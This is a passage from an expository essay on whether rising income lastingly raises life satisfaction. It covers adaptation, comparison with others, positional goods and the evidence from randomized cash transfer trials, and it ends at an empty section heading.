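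With 60 per cent adaptation, the same raises would lift her satisfaction by 0.08 points every year indefinitely. So if national happiness is flat, either people adapt completely to their incomes or something else cancels the gain that remains. Other people's incomes could cancel it. In the Dutch model by Kapteyn and colleagues, they make up a third of a person's standard, so someone who alone gets a raise keeps about a third of the benefit, and when everyone gets the same raise nobody keeps any. But the second result is an assumption, because the model treats the standard as an average of incomes, which always rises in step when all the incomes do.

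### What happened to people who received a windfall

The classic evidence for adaptation is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, who had received about $480,000 on average, with people from the same area who had not won. The winners were no happier, and they took less pleasure in ordinary activities such as watching television or seeing friends.

Brickman's study of 22 lottery winners is too small to show that money has no lasting effect. By chance alone, the average of 22 people will typically be off by about 0.2 SD, not counting error in the comparison group. The best later estimate, from Sweden, implies that $480,000 raises life satisfaction by a little under 0.2 SD, or perhaps 0.6 SD after allowing for inflation since the 1970s. Brickman's study would probably have missed the smaller effect and might well have missed the larger. Galiani,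 Gertler and Undurraga (2015) also warn in *The Half-Life of Happiness* that the winners and the comparison group were self-selected.

The Swedish estimate comes from *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), which surveyed 3,362 lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Chance decided how much each player got. Some had won a place on a television show, where another draw gave them between $7,000 and $700,000. In another lottery, the researchers compared each big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

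Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points on the 0-to-10 scale. This small effect lasted, and if anything it was larger among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, with an estimate of 0.058 SD. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as big and could have been zero. Satisfaction with personal finances rose most, and it was the only measure on which the effect seemed to shrink over time.

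Most winners spent the money slowly, over more than a decade, and worked only a little less. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is worth about $6,000 a year, so Lindqvist and colleagues could compare it with ordinary differences in income. The effect of the prize on life satisfaction was about as large as the difference in life satisfaction between Swedes whose incomes differed by that amount. For happiness and mental health, the effect was only about a third as large as the corresponding difference. This suggests that comparing people with different incomes at one moment gives a roughly accurate estimate of how money affects their judgement of their lives, but greatly exaggerates how much it improves their mood.

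The study did not survey winners in their first five years, and in the worked example almost all of the fading happens within that time. The winners may have been thrilled at first and then lost most of the thrill. The survey measured only the gain in satisfaction that remained, which was above zero.

In an experiment in Latin American slums, researchers observed some of the early fading in satisfaction. The charity TECHO builds houses of 18 square metres, with insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, for families who live on dirt floors under cardboard or plastic. Each house costs under $1,000, and the family pays a tenth. Because it could not help everyone, TECHO drew lots among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. It built in two phases, so when the researchers returned, some families had lived in their houses for about 16 months and others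 for about 24.

After 16 months, the new houses had raised the share of people satisfied with their quality of life by about 40 per cent. Galiani and colleagues found that the gain was 60 per cent smaller among families who had lived in their houses eight months longer. Satisfaction with floors, walls and roofs followed a similar pattern. The remaining gain was still large, at about 0.25 standard deviations. This equals the gap in satisfaction between slum dwellers whose monthly incomes per head differ by $125, in places where the average income per head was $55.

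Two points in time are not enough to show how much of the gain eventually remains. If 60 per cent of it disappears every eight months, 16 per cent is left after 16 months and almost nothing after three years. If people adapt partly and then stop, as in the right-hand column of the table, the remaining 40 per cent could be permanent. The researchers also did not randomly choose which settlements got their houses first, though the two groups had looked alike beforehand.

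The result counts against the hope that people never get used to having their basic needs met. Di Tella and MacCulloch (2008), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income beyond "Basic Needs"*, had found some support for that hope. In the poorer half of the nations they studied, the data were consistent with economic growth since the 1960s having brought as much happiness as earlier growth. In wealthy German households and in the richer half of European nations, higher incomes brought no lasting happiness, though Di Tella and MacCulloch add that getting used to the money may take more than five years. People may adapt differently to a house than to an income, because a new roof stays the same from year to year while extra income can pay for something new each month.

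The strongest evidence for full adaptation comes from a German survey that questioned the same people year after year. *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2007) found that people adapted to a rise in income within four years but showed no clear sign of adapting to a rise in status. In the year of the change, a rise in income of about half a standard deviation brought as much happiness as a rise in status of one standard deviation. Over five years, it took an income rise of nearly three standard deviations to match the same rise in status. If status kept all of its effect, income lost about four-fifths of its own. People on the left adapted to income but not to status, while people on the right adapted to status but not to income.

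The German and Swedish results are hard to reconcile. Income changes in a survey are not random, and a higher salary often brings longer hours or a more stressful job, which may lower satisfaction only after a year or two. People also misremember what they earn, which makes the effects of past raises look weaker than they were. Lottery prizes have neither problem, so the Swedish study deserves more weight on whether money has a lasting effect. The German study is better evidence on status, which lottery prizes do not confer. If people get used to income faster than to rank, a society could make everyone richer and still leave them concerned about rank.

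### Why a missing plateau cuts both ways

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, Killingsworth argues that the wealthy would eventually stop chasing money if extra money did less and less for them. Because each percentage gain adds as much to their happiness as to anyone else's, they carry on, and inequality persists. Elsewhere he finds the lack of a satiation point comforting, because it suggests that people who pursue money are not pursuing something useless.

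Both conclusions can be true, but they have opposite implications for the argument about insatiable wants. If well-being keeps rising with money, people always have a reason to want more, however rich they are. But each increase also makes them better off, so neither their pursuit of money nor a government's effort to make them richer is wasted. If well-being leveled off, pursuing more money above that point would be futile, but people would also have less reason to resent not having it.

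A plateau probably would not stop people from wanting more, though. Many of the millionaires from the previous section expected doubling their wealth to make them a point happier, yet those worth more than $10 million were at most 0.3 points happier than those worth $1 million to $2 million. If people overestimate the benefits of money by that much, they could keep chasing it long after it stopped making them happier. They may never learn that they were wrong, since nobody can live the same life at two levels of wealth.

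Getting richer would bring no lasting satisfaction only if people adapted to it fully, or if comparison with others cancelled whatever gain remained. Swedish lottery winners are good evidence against full adaptation, at least when only one person gets richer, but the gain they kept was small. Based on the Swedish figures, doubling a person's income would raise her life satisfaction by 0.5 to 0.7 points out of ten, even if she didn't adapt at all.

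Even partial adaptation to higher income creates a risk for a society that counts on growth to keep people content. A woman who gets a $2,000 raise every year, and gets used to 60 per cent of each one, would become slowly more satisfied while the raises last. If they stopped, the income she is used to would keep rising for a few years, and her satisfaction would drop by about a quarter of a point even though her income had not fallen.

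## Comparison with others and goods that cannot be multiplied

The Swedish lottery winners got richer while the people around them did not. If everybody got richer at once, how much of that small lasting gain remained would depend on whom people compare themselves with and how much the comparison matters to them.

### Relative deprivation

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues surveyed American soldiers for the US Army during the Second World War and published the results in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. The soldiers' dissatisfaction depended less on the hardship they endured than on how the units or groups they compared themselves with were doing, according to the summary in *Keeping up with the e-Joneses* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2018). In the best-known example, men in the Air Corps were promoted far more often than men in the Military Police, yet the military policemen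 had a better opinion of their chances of promotion.

If two of the ten equally able men in a platoon are promoted, the other eight can accept it easily, since most of their friends are in the same position. In a similar platoon where six are promoted, each of the four left behind sees six men no better than himself promoted ahead of him. The second platoon may contain angrier men, even though three times as many were promoted. Stouffer's team called this relative deprivation, the resentful judgement that one has less than comparable others or than one deserves. They proposed the idea afterwards to explain puzzling survey answers and never measured it directly.

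The British sociologist W. G. Runciman gave the idea a stricter definition in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). A person is relatively deprived of something if he doesn't have it, sees that others do, wants it, and thinks it feasible that he should have it. This explains how a gain can feel like a loss. A nurse is pleased with her 3 per cent raise until she learns that the nurses on the next ward got 6 per cent. She is better off than last month, but she now lacks something that others have and that she evidently could have had. A peasant who believes that lords are born to own land may long for a field of his own without being relatively deprived of it, because he can't imagine getting one.

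When Runciman surveyed people in England and Wales in 1962, manual workers mostly compared themselves with people in circumstances like their own, so they resented the inequality between classes much less than its size would suggest. The psychologist Leon Festinger had argued in 1954 that people lose interest in comparing themselves with someone as the difference between them grows. On that view, most people are more likely to compare themselves with a colleague who has a slightly better car than with a billionaire.

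Researchers rarely know who belongs to a person's reference group, the people she compares herself with. Kapteyn and colleagues guessed that Dutch households would compare themselves with others of similar age, education and employment status. They found almost no support for this in their data and could not rule out that these groupings were irrelevant. Most studies use the average income of an area or a workplace instead, and if that is the wrong group, they will underestimate the effect of comparison.

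### When everyone's income rises

Economists often write satisfaction with one's income as

S = ln y − θ ln ȳ,

where y is a person's own income, ȳ is the average income of her reference group, and θ (theta) is the weight of other people's incomes relative to her own. If θ is 0, she ignores them. If θ is 1, the formula becomes ln(y/ȳ), and only the ratio of her income to theirs matters.

Doubling an income adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its logarithm. The table shows how one person's satisfaction changes.

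| Whose income doubles | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers alone | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Everyone's | +0.69 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Everyone's except hers | 0 | −0.35 | −0.69 |

When all incomes grow by a factor g, satisfaction rises by (1 − θ) ln g. At θ = 0.5, everyone's income must double twice to raise a person's satisfaction as much as doubling only that person's income would. At θ = 1, general growth does not raise satisfaction at all, which would produce the Easterlin paradox.

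Needed income works in the same way. In the earlier example, a woman on $50,000 chased a target that settled at $100,000, because the formula contained a fixed $100,000. If other people's incomes take its place, the formula becomes

needed income = c × own^0.6 × others^0.4,

where c expresses how demanding the standard is. Let c be 1, and let the people around her average $100,000. She says she needs $66,000, as before. If she alone gets richer, she will have enough at $100,000. But suppose that all incomes rise tenfold. She now has $500,000, the others average $1 million, and she says she needs $660,000. She is still 32 per cent short, and in dollars her shortfall has grown from $16,000 to $160,000. It will never close, because 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, so that her needs rise exactly as fast as everybody's income.

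Even then, a household has enough once its income reaches about 70 per cent of the median in its reference group, using the weights that Kapteyn and colleagues estimated for making ends meet and a c of about 0.89. Below that line, only catching up with other people helps. Growth gives some relief while it lasts, because people's standards lag behind their incomes. When incomes rise by 2 per cent a year, the line drops to about 63 per cent of the median, and at 5 per cent a year it drops to about 55 per cent. If incomes fell by more than 8 per cent a year, even the median household could not make ends meet.

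The permanent shortfall depends on the two weights adding up to 1, which Kapteyn and colleagues assumed. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.2 and the woman again started 32 per cent short, she would be 15 per cent short after all incomes doubled once, and she would have enough after they doubled again. Over the decades, the answers to Gallup's question about getting along have mostly risen more slowly than average income, so the shortfall in getting by probably closes slowly. The "minimum comfort" budgets kept pace with income, which suggests that a shortfall in comfort persists as incomes rise.

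### Rank, ratio and gap

People who compare themselves with others may care about their rank (how many people have more), the ratio between their income and other people's, or the absolute gap between their income and the top incomes. These can move in different directions. If a worker's pay rises from $50,000 to $100,000 while the director's rises from $500,000 to $900,000, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 9, but the gap grows from $450,000 to $800,000.

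| What changes | Worker's rank | Director's pay as a multiple | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | same | 10 | $450,000 |
| Both incomes double | same | 10 | $900,000 |
| Both get $50,000 more | same | 5.5 | $450,000 |
| The director's pay is halved | same | 5 | $200,000 |
| A colleague on $49,000 gets $51,000 | one lower | 10 | $450,000 |

If all incomes grow by the same percentage, a worker who cares about the ratio between richer people's incomes and his own is no better off, and one who cares about the absolute gap is worse off. Redistribution can shrink both the ratio and the gap. But it doesn't help someone who cares about rank unless it changes the order of incomes, and then whoever moves up pushes somebody else down, so no policy can raise everyone's rank.

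### Looking up other people's pay

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a California newspaper, put the pay of the state's public employees into a searchable online database. The information had always been public, but getting it took a written request. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, then surveyed everyone at those campuses a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 per cent to almost half. Of the people it prompted to look, 87 per cent checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

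Satisfaction with pay and jobs fell by about 0.1 SD among employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, making it a fifth higher than among similar employees who got no email. Those above the median were no more satisfied than before, so the comparisons lowered satisfaction on balance. Most of the decline was among the lowest-paid quarter of each department. When Card and colleagues included both pay rank and distance from the median in one model, rank predicted the fall in satisfaction and distance added nothing significant.

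The 0.1 SD is an average over everyone who got the email, including many who never opened the site or had already used it. The effect on people who looked because of the email could be up to 3.6 times as large, though these were probably the people who cared most. The email mentioned pay inequality, which could itself have upset people, but when Card and colleagues sent some employees a similar email about a list of top administrators' salaries, it had no significant effect on the low-paid. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and it asked about work a few days after the news, not about life as a whole. The lack of any gain at the top also depends on the comparison group, since professors who earned more than the median professor on their whole campus did become more satisfied.

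A larger, unplanned version of this experiment took place in Norway. Tax records there had long been open to inspection, but from 2001 anyone could look up anyone else's income online. The change itself made nobody richer or poorer. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) found that it widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. Easier access to other people's incomes therefore accounted for about 22 per cent of the later happiness gap (0.29/1.29), in addition to any effect of the comparisons Norwegians already made.

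Not everyone enjoys a high rank. In a 2018 experiment for *Where Do I Rank?* (2021), Yamamura told 2,331 Japanese people how their household income ranked among people of the same age, education and prefecture. Those told they ranked higher reported being happier than those told they ranked lower, although learning one's rank at all tended to lower well-being. Ranking high did not make people happier if they trusted others or made a point of returning favours. Yamamura attributes this to sympathy for the people below them.

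### Neighbours

The best-known estimate of how much other people's incomes matter comes from Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), which matched Americans' reported well-being to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in one's own income, which puts θ near 1. Luttmer used data on the same people at two times to argue that neither the kind of people who move to rich areas nor a shift in what they mean by "happy" explains the result.

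Having richer neighbours can also make people better off. Rich neighbours pay for better parks and schools, but they also push up rents. Their success may be a sign that one's own prospects are good, and people may envy them or be pleased for them. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) tests a model with all of these channels on Gallup data. Higher incomes nearby went with greater well-being, while higher incomes across the wider region went with less, so a single θ for "other people" averages over effects with opposite signs.

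None of these area averages is random, but lottery prizes are. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode, which covers about 19 households, and everyone there who holds a ticket wins cash and possibly a new BMW. According to Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008), in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, about a third of the households in a typical winning postcode receive a sum worth about eight months' income, and their neighbours get nothing. The neighbours spent more on cars and on the outside of their houses. In a later version of the study, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), people without a ticket who lived next door to a winner had markedly higher car consumption than other people without a ticket. (Most of those who won a BMW turned it into cash.)

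Six months after the draw, Kuhn and colleagues found the winners no happier and their neighbours no less happy. This is weak evidence that θ is 0, because a study that could not detect the effect of eight months' income on the winners had little chance of detecting an effect on their neighbours. Based on the Swedish estimate, a prize of $30,000 should raise life satisfaction by about 0.01 SD, which is far too little to notice. The study is better evidence about behaviour, since neighbours responded by spending on things that can be seen from the street, even though they did not report feeling any worse.

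### Screens and reference groups

A person's reference group can become richer without anyone earning more if she starts watching richer people. Suppose θ is 0.5, and television or a phone raises the average income of the people she compares herself with from $50,000 to $100,000. By the formula she loses 0.35, as much as if her own income had fallen by 29 per cent.

Sabatini and Sarracino tested this for social networks with an Italian household survey from 2010 to 2012 that covered nearly 48,000 people in each wave. Users of sites such as Facebook and Twitter were more dissatisfied with their finances than comparable non-users. The effect seemed stronger than that of watching television, was strongest among the young, and was similar for men and women. A plausible reason, they suggest, is that people who would be tactful in person post their good news to everyone at once, as when a happily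 married person's anniversary photos reach a friend who has just divorced.

Dissatisfied people may also spend more time online. To address this, Sabatini and Sarracino relied on the fact that hills and old telephone lines determined which Italian regions got fast internet early. This helps only if terrain doesn't affect how people feel about their money in other ways, which is doubtful because Italy's regions differ so much in wealth. Respondents were also not asked whom they compared themselves with, so comparison is inferred from their dissatisfaction. Social media feeds have shown many more strangers since 2012, and we can't tell from the Italian data what effect this has had.

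Sabatini and Sarracino also describe earlier work on television, in which extra income added significantly less to the well-being of heavy viewers than to that of other people. Festinger argued that people ignore those far above them, but if screens bring the very rich into people's reference groups, this tendency protects an unequal society less than it used to.

### A hundred houses by the sea

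Comparison is partly a matter of feeling, and someone might hope to grow out of it. But some goods would be limited even if nobody felt envy. Suppose a town of 1,000 households has 100 seafront houses, which go to whoever will pay most. The price settles near what the 101st household would offer. If that household earns $150,000 and would pay six times its income, the price is about $900,000. If all incomes then double, the household would pay $1.8 million, so the price doubles and the same 100 families live by the sea. An owner who sells and leaves the town makes money, but that money comes from the buyer.

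In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods: their supply cannot grow with wealth, or their value lies in others not having them. He compared the pursuit of them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Education can work like this. If employers hire the best-qualified applicants, and everyone studies for two more years to stand out, the same people get the same jobs two years later. (They may also have learned something, so education is only partly positional.)

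Uneven growth is worse. Suppose the 50 richest households in the town triple their incomes and each buys a second seafront house for guests, while everyone else's income rises by 20 per cent. The next 50 families now have to live inland, although they are richer than before. Their loss is real, and they would suffer it even if they never compared themselves with their neighbours. The same is true of parents who stretch their budgets to buy a house near a good school.

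Another economist, Robert Frank, argued that this makes people compete harder over things others can see, such as houses and cars, than over leisure or savings. In a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half of the respondents preferred having half the purchasing power if it meant having more than other people. They were much less competitive about vacation time. If Frank is right, this competition is part of why people with several times the income of 1930 have not settled for Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Each household works longer to keep its place, but the others do the same, so their relative positions don't change and they all have less free time.

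Positional goods take up only part of a budget, though. When the town's incomes doubled, everyone could afford twice as many factory-made goods. The supply of positional goods is not entirely fixed either. The town could replace the hundred houses with blocks of flats, and another coast might come into fashion, but the town can't build more of "the best view in town".

### How much of the gain survives

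In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that people judge themselves on many scales and tend to favour those on which they do well. Someone who earns little may be the best chess player in his club or a much-loved member of his parish. People can also change the group they compare themselves with, as Frank pointed out in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), and some of the low-paid Californian employees seem to have had this in mind when they started thinking about new jobs. Far more people can therefore rank highly than if income were the only scale. But being good at chess won't get anyone a house by the sea or a place at a good school if these go to the highest bidder. The more things a society sells this way, the more reason its members have to care about money, even if they don't admire it.

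Another reply is that other people's success can be encouraging. The economist Albert Hirschman (1973) compared it to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers in the stuck lane cheer up because they expect their turn to come soon. If their turn doesn't come, they become furious. Card and colleagues looked for this effect in California, where learning that coworkers earned more could have raised low-paid workers' hopes. The workers' satisfaction fell instead, although some may have expected a raise and still resented not having had it already. People's patience with those ahead of them probably depends on how recently their own situation improved.

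The size of θ is the weakest point in the argument that comparison cancels growth. Luttmer estimates it at near 1. The assumptions in Kapteyn and colleagues' model imply a value of 1. Stevenson and Wolfers, who dispute the Easterlin paradox, argue that absolute income matters much more than relative income, which would put θ near 0.

These differences are large in practice. Going by the Swedish figures, doubling one person's income adds 0.5 to 0.7 points to her life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Suppose everyone's income grows eightfold over a century, which is three doublings and the top of Keynes's range. Average satisfaction would rise by 1.5 to 2.1 points at θ = 0 and by about 0.8 to 1 point at θ = 0.5, still a clear improvement. At θ = 0.9 it would rise by less than a quarter of a point, well under what one person would gain from doubling her income while everyone else's stayed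 the same.

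## What cash transfers do to satisfaction and expectations

The Swedish lottery winners got their money once and had to decide how to spread it over time. A government that wanted to keep people content would more likely make regular payments. Researchers have tested this with unconditional cash transfers, which come with no requirements on how people spend the money or what they do. The best trials choose recipients at random, so later differences between them and the people who weren't chosen come from the payment or from chance.

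Extra money could fail to keep people content for three reasons, which are easy to confuse but have different symptoms. A man who starts to receive $500 a month may get used to it, and after a year feel much as he did before. He may notice more needs, because he can now afford a dentist and learns that he has six bad teeth. Or he may come to see the payment as his right, so that he takes little pleasure in it and gets angry if it shrinks. Any of these could explain why the Athenians wanted a third obol.

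| | While the payments continue | If they get larger | If they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting used to the money | Satisfaction rises, then falls back | It rises again, and fades again | It drops below the old level for a while |
| Noticing more needs | Satisfaction may fall at once, and people say they need more | It improves once the sum covers the needs | The needs stay in view |
| Treating it as an entitlement | Little change | People soon count the larger sum as their due | Anger, even among people no poorer than before the payments began |

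### A thousand dollars a month

From late 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Researchers at OpenResearch, an American non-profit, and several universities followed both groups. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants were 21 to 40 years old and that their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019. The $1,000 payments added roughly 40 per cent to that income. Since 97 per cent of participants answered the survey midway through and 96 per cent at the end, dropouts can't explain the results.

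Recipients bought more of nearly everything and, on balance, saved almost none of the money. They and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. For every dollar they received, their households' other income fell by a little under 30 cents.

In the first year, recipients were more satisfied than the control group on every measure: life as a whole, particular areas such as health and living standards, and the balance of good and bad feelings. In the second year, the gains were smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, recipients were slightly less satisfied than the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the three years, their life satisfaction was 0.04 points lower than the control group's on a 0-to-10 scale, with a margin of error of 0.1 points. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues,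 2024) also found large improvements in stress and food security that soon disappeared. A one-year trial would have suggested lasting gains.

The gain in life satisfaction one should have expected depends on how quickly people use up the money. Control households had an average income of $48,200 during the trial. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group and gave up about $3,200 of other income, so they ended up about 17 per cent better off. Swedes whose incomes differ by 17 per cent differ by about 0.1 to 0.15 points in life satisfaction. Had recipients spread the $34,000 over decades, as the Swedish lottery winners did, the lottery results would predict a gain of only about 0.02 points, which the trial could not have detected. But they used up most of the money within three years, so the larger prediction is the relevant one, and the trial all but rules out an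 average gain of more than 0.06 points.

Rising and then fading satisfaction is what hedonic adaptation predicts. Eva Vivalt, the study's lead author, calls adaptation a very strong contender but has listed several other explanations:

- Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Many experts expected larger effects, so recipients may have too.
- People misjudged their prospects. Almost everyone who left a job thought they would find another acceptable one within six months, and only about a third did.
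- People who do more have more that can go wrong. Someone buys a car and a thief breaks into it, or moves to a new flat and finds that the gas bill is too high.
- Incomes rose in both groups, so the payments became a smaller boost.
- The first year fell in the worst of the pandemic, when cash may have done more good than usual.
- Towards the end, people may have dreaded the last payment.

Rising incomes can explain only part of the fading. By the logarithmic formula, a payment worth 24 per cent of income adds about two-thirds as much satisfaction as one worth 38 per cent, so the gain should have shrunk by about a third, not vanished. Dread of the last payment fits the final year better than the second, when much of the gain had already gone. The pandemic is harder to rule out, because everyone in the trial started at about the same time. Disappointment and misjudged plans are also possible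 explanations, and they matter for the argument about insatiable wants because more realistic promises might have helped recipients who were let down after hoping for too much, but not those who had simply got used to the money.

### A German trial with the opposite result

In spring 2021 the German organisation Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") began paying 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. More than two million people had registered for the trial. The researchers picked people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. They sorted them into blocks of 32 with similar incomes, moods and political views, and drew two recipients from each block. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) compare the recipients with the 1,580 people who were not paid.

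Recipients' life satisfaction was 0.43 SD higher than the control group's over the three years, and the gain hardly changed from one survey to the next. On an index that combines life satisfaction, mental health and a sense of purpose, they scored 0.38 SD higher during the payments, 0.33 SD higher six months after the last one and 0.36 SD higher a year after that. If they had fully adapted to the extra €1,200 a month, they should have felt worse than the control group once it stopped.

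The two trials differed in ways that may explain some of this. The American money went to households of about three people, or roughly $333 a person, while each German recipient controlled the whole sum. Bohmann and colleagues think this control mattered most. German recipients saved about a third of the money, saw more of their friends, slept more and felt freer to run their own lives. They also kept working, and Germany's health insurance and welfare state may have protected them from some of the setbacks American recipients faced.

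Even so, the German gain is larger than one would expect from the money alone. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 per cent, and Swedes whose incomes differ by that much differ by about 0.13 to 0.37 SD in life satisfaction. Winning a coveted place in a famous experiment may have raised recipients' satisfaction, or missing out may have lowered the control group's. Bohmann and colleagues checked for disappointment and for a wish to please the researchers, and think neither is likely to explain the results. With only 107 recipients, the true gain could easily be 0.2 SD smaller or larger than estimated.

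The German gain did fade on one measure, satisfaction with income. The Swedish lottery winners' satisfaction with their finances seemed to fade in the same way. People may get used to having more money while still enjoying what it lets them do, such as sleeping properly or seeing friends. The trials are therefore better evidence that people adapt to money itself than that their satisfaction returns completely to its old level. The American result does look like a complete return, and neither team has shown which of the differences between the trials explains why the results differ.

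### Finding out how much one owes

*How Effective Is (More) Money?* (Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a non-profit organisation gave some poor Americans a single payment of $500 or $2,000 between July 2020 and May 2021. For the typical participant, these sums equalled half a month's and two months' household income. Of 5,243 people who had applied to the organisation for pandemic relief, 1,374 were randomly assigned to receive $500, 699 to receive $2,000 and 3,170 to receive nothing. One, six and 15 weeks later, the researchers invited all of them to answer surveys about their finances, mood, health and thinking.

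Recipients of either sum reported significantly worse finances, mood and health than the control group in every survey, and $2,000 did as badly as $500. The researchers also paid 477 social scientists and policymakers and 971 ordinary Americans to predict the results. Both groups expected the cash to help on every measure, by between 0.16 and 0.65 SD, and expected the larger sum to help more. Bank records, which 43 per cent of participants agreed to share, show that recipients spent the money within weeks, apparently mostly on bills and other necessities.

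Recipients did worse mainly on questions that asked them to judge their situation, such as how stressed they felt about money. They differed less from non-recipients on questions about amounts of money or the number of days something happened. So the money seems to have made recipients feel worse about their circumstances, but it probably did not damage the circumstances themselves.

Part of the apparent harm may come from differences in who answered the surveys. Only 80 per cent of the control group took at least one later survey, against 90 per cent of those who got $500 and 88 per cent of those who got $2,000. If the $2,000 led eight more people in every hundred to answer, and those eight were one standard deviation (SD) worse off than the rest, the group's average would fall by 0.09 SD (8/88) even if the money had harmed nobody. But missing answers can't plausibly hide a large benefit.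 Experts expected $2,000 to improve people's finances by 0.49 SD after a week, and the eight would have to be more than five SDs worse off than everyone else to hide an effect that size. Jaroszewicz and colleagues tried many such corrections and concluded that the harm might be exaggerated but that a meaningful benefit was very unlikely.

They explain the result by the needs that people had been avoiding. In their model, a person can manage her bills and debts passively or actively over two periods. Passive management takes no effort or worry at first, but she doesn't notice when a debt has grown. Active management takes both, but lets her pay things off early. A windfall makes it worthwhile to become active, and she then discovers she owes more than she thought.

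A woman who knows she is $800 behind on her rent might leave other letters unopened in a drawer, because reading them while she is broke would only upset her. If she then receives $2,000, she goes through the drawer to see what she can pay and finds a hospital bill for $1,400 and $1,000 owed on the car, so she owes $3,200 in all. After spending the $2,000 she still owes $1,200. Her debts have fallen by almost two-thirds, but the debts she knows about have risen from $800 to $1,200. In the model she feels worse now but is better off over both periods together, because she has paid earlier. With $3,000 she would have only $200 left to pay and would probably feel relieved at once.

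Recipients' answers fit this account. They thought more about money than the control group, said they needed more of it, in more areas of spending, to meet their household's obligations, and felt more overwhelmed by the needs of people outside the household. When the researchers controlled for these answers, the estimated harm from the cash shrank or disappeared. This evidence is limited, because people who already feel low may also see more needs around them. A separate trial gives better support. When researchers paid off people's medical debts, mental health did not improve on average, and it got worse among people randomly chosen to receive a phone call drawing attention to the relief.

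The model also predicts that larger windfalls hurt less, yet people who got $2,000 felt no better than people who got $500. Perhaps the $2,000 made people notice more of their needs. The surveys ended after 15 weeks, so the model's prediction that people feel better later is untested. The OpenResearch recipients became more satisfied at first, so noticing more needs seems to reduce the benefit of small, single payments more than that of large, regular ones.

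This is the closest an experiment has come to showing how money affects the income people say they need. That income rose when people got money, as the surveys in earlier sections would suggest. But it rose because people had looked at their bills, and enough money to cover those bills might have stopped it from rising further.

### Where people are poorest

Cash has done more for satisfaction in poor countries. *The impact of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing and mental health* (McGuire, Bach-Mortensen and Kaiser, 2020) combined 37 studies of 112,245 people in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, recipients scored about 0.10 SD higher on a combined measure of life satisfaction, happiness and mental health, or about 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The payments averaged $38 a month after adjusting for local prices. The gain shrank by about 0.02 SD a year.

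If that decline continued in a straight line, the effects of a typical transfer would take ten years to vanish, according to Orkin and Ridley's review, *Psychology and Cash Transfers*. Few studies have followed people for more than five years, so the second half of that projection is guesswork. The average also hides large differences between programmes. McGuire and colleagues calculate that a new, similar study could plausibly find anything from almost no gain to a gain of 0.2 SD. Fifteen of the 37 studies did not assign the money at random, and only nine had registered their plans in advance.

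Two findings suggest that grateful recipients are not just telling researchers what they want to hear. Orkin and Ridley describe an experiment in which interviewers told some people that they expected them to have a high depression score and others that they expected a low one, and the answers did not differ. They also report a lasting 18 per cent fall in suicides where Indonesia introduced conditional cash transfers, which politeness can't explain.

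The charity GiveDirectly runs the best-known programme, which sends money to poor households in East Africa by mobile phone. *Household Response to Income Changes* (Haushofer and Shapiro, 2013) evaluates its work in rural Kenya between 2011 and 2013. Shapiro had co-founded the charity. Households got either $404, about twice what an average household there consumed in a month, or $1,520. Some got it all at once and others over nine months. About four months after the payments ended, recipients were 0.19 standard deviations happier and 0.15 standard deviations more satisfied with life than the control group. Monthly spending on everyday items had risen from $157 to $194, and many more families had a metal roof, especially those paid all at once.

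The gain in spending shrank from $29 a month shortly after the payments to $19 about seven months after they ended. The money was running out, so a fall in satisfaction would not show that people had adapted to being richer. The same problem affects many of the 37 studies. Continuing payments are a better test, and researchers in Kenya are running a study in which people receive money every month for twelve years. Orkin and Ridley expect its results on well-being by 2030.

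How people get the money may also matter. Among refugees in Bangladesh who had few chances to work, a paid job improved mental health four times as much as the same amount of money given without work.

### The neighbours of recipients

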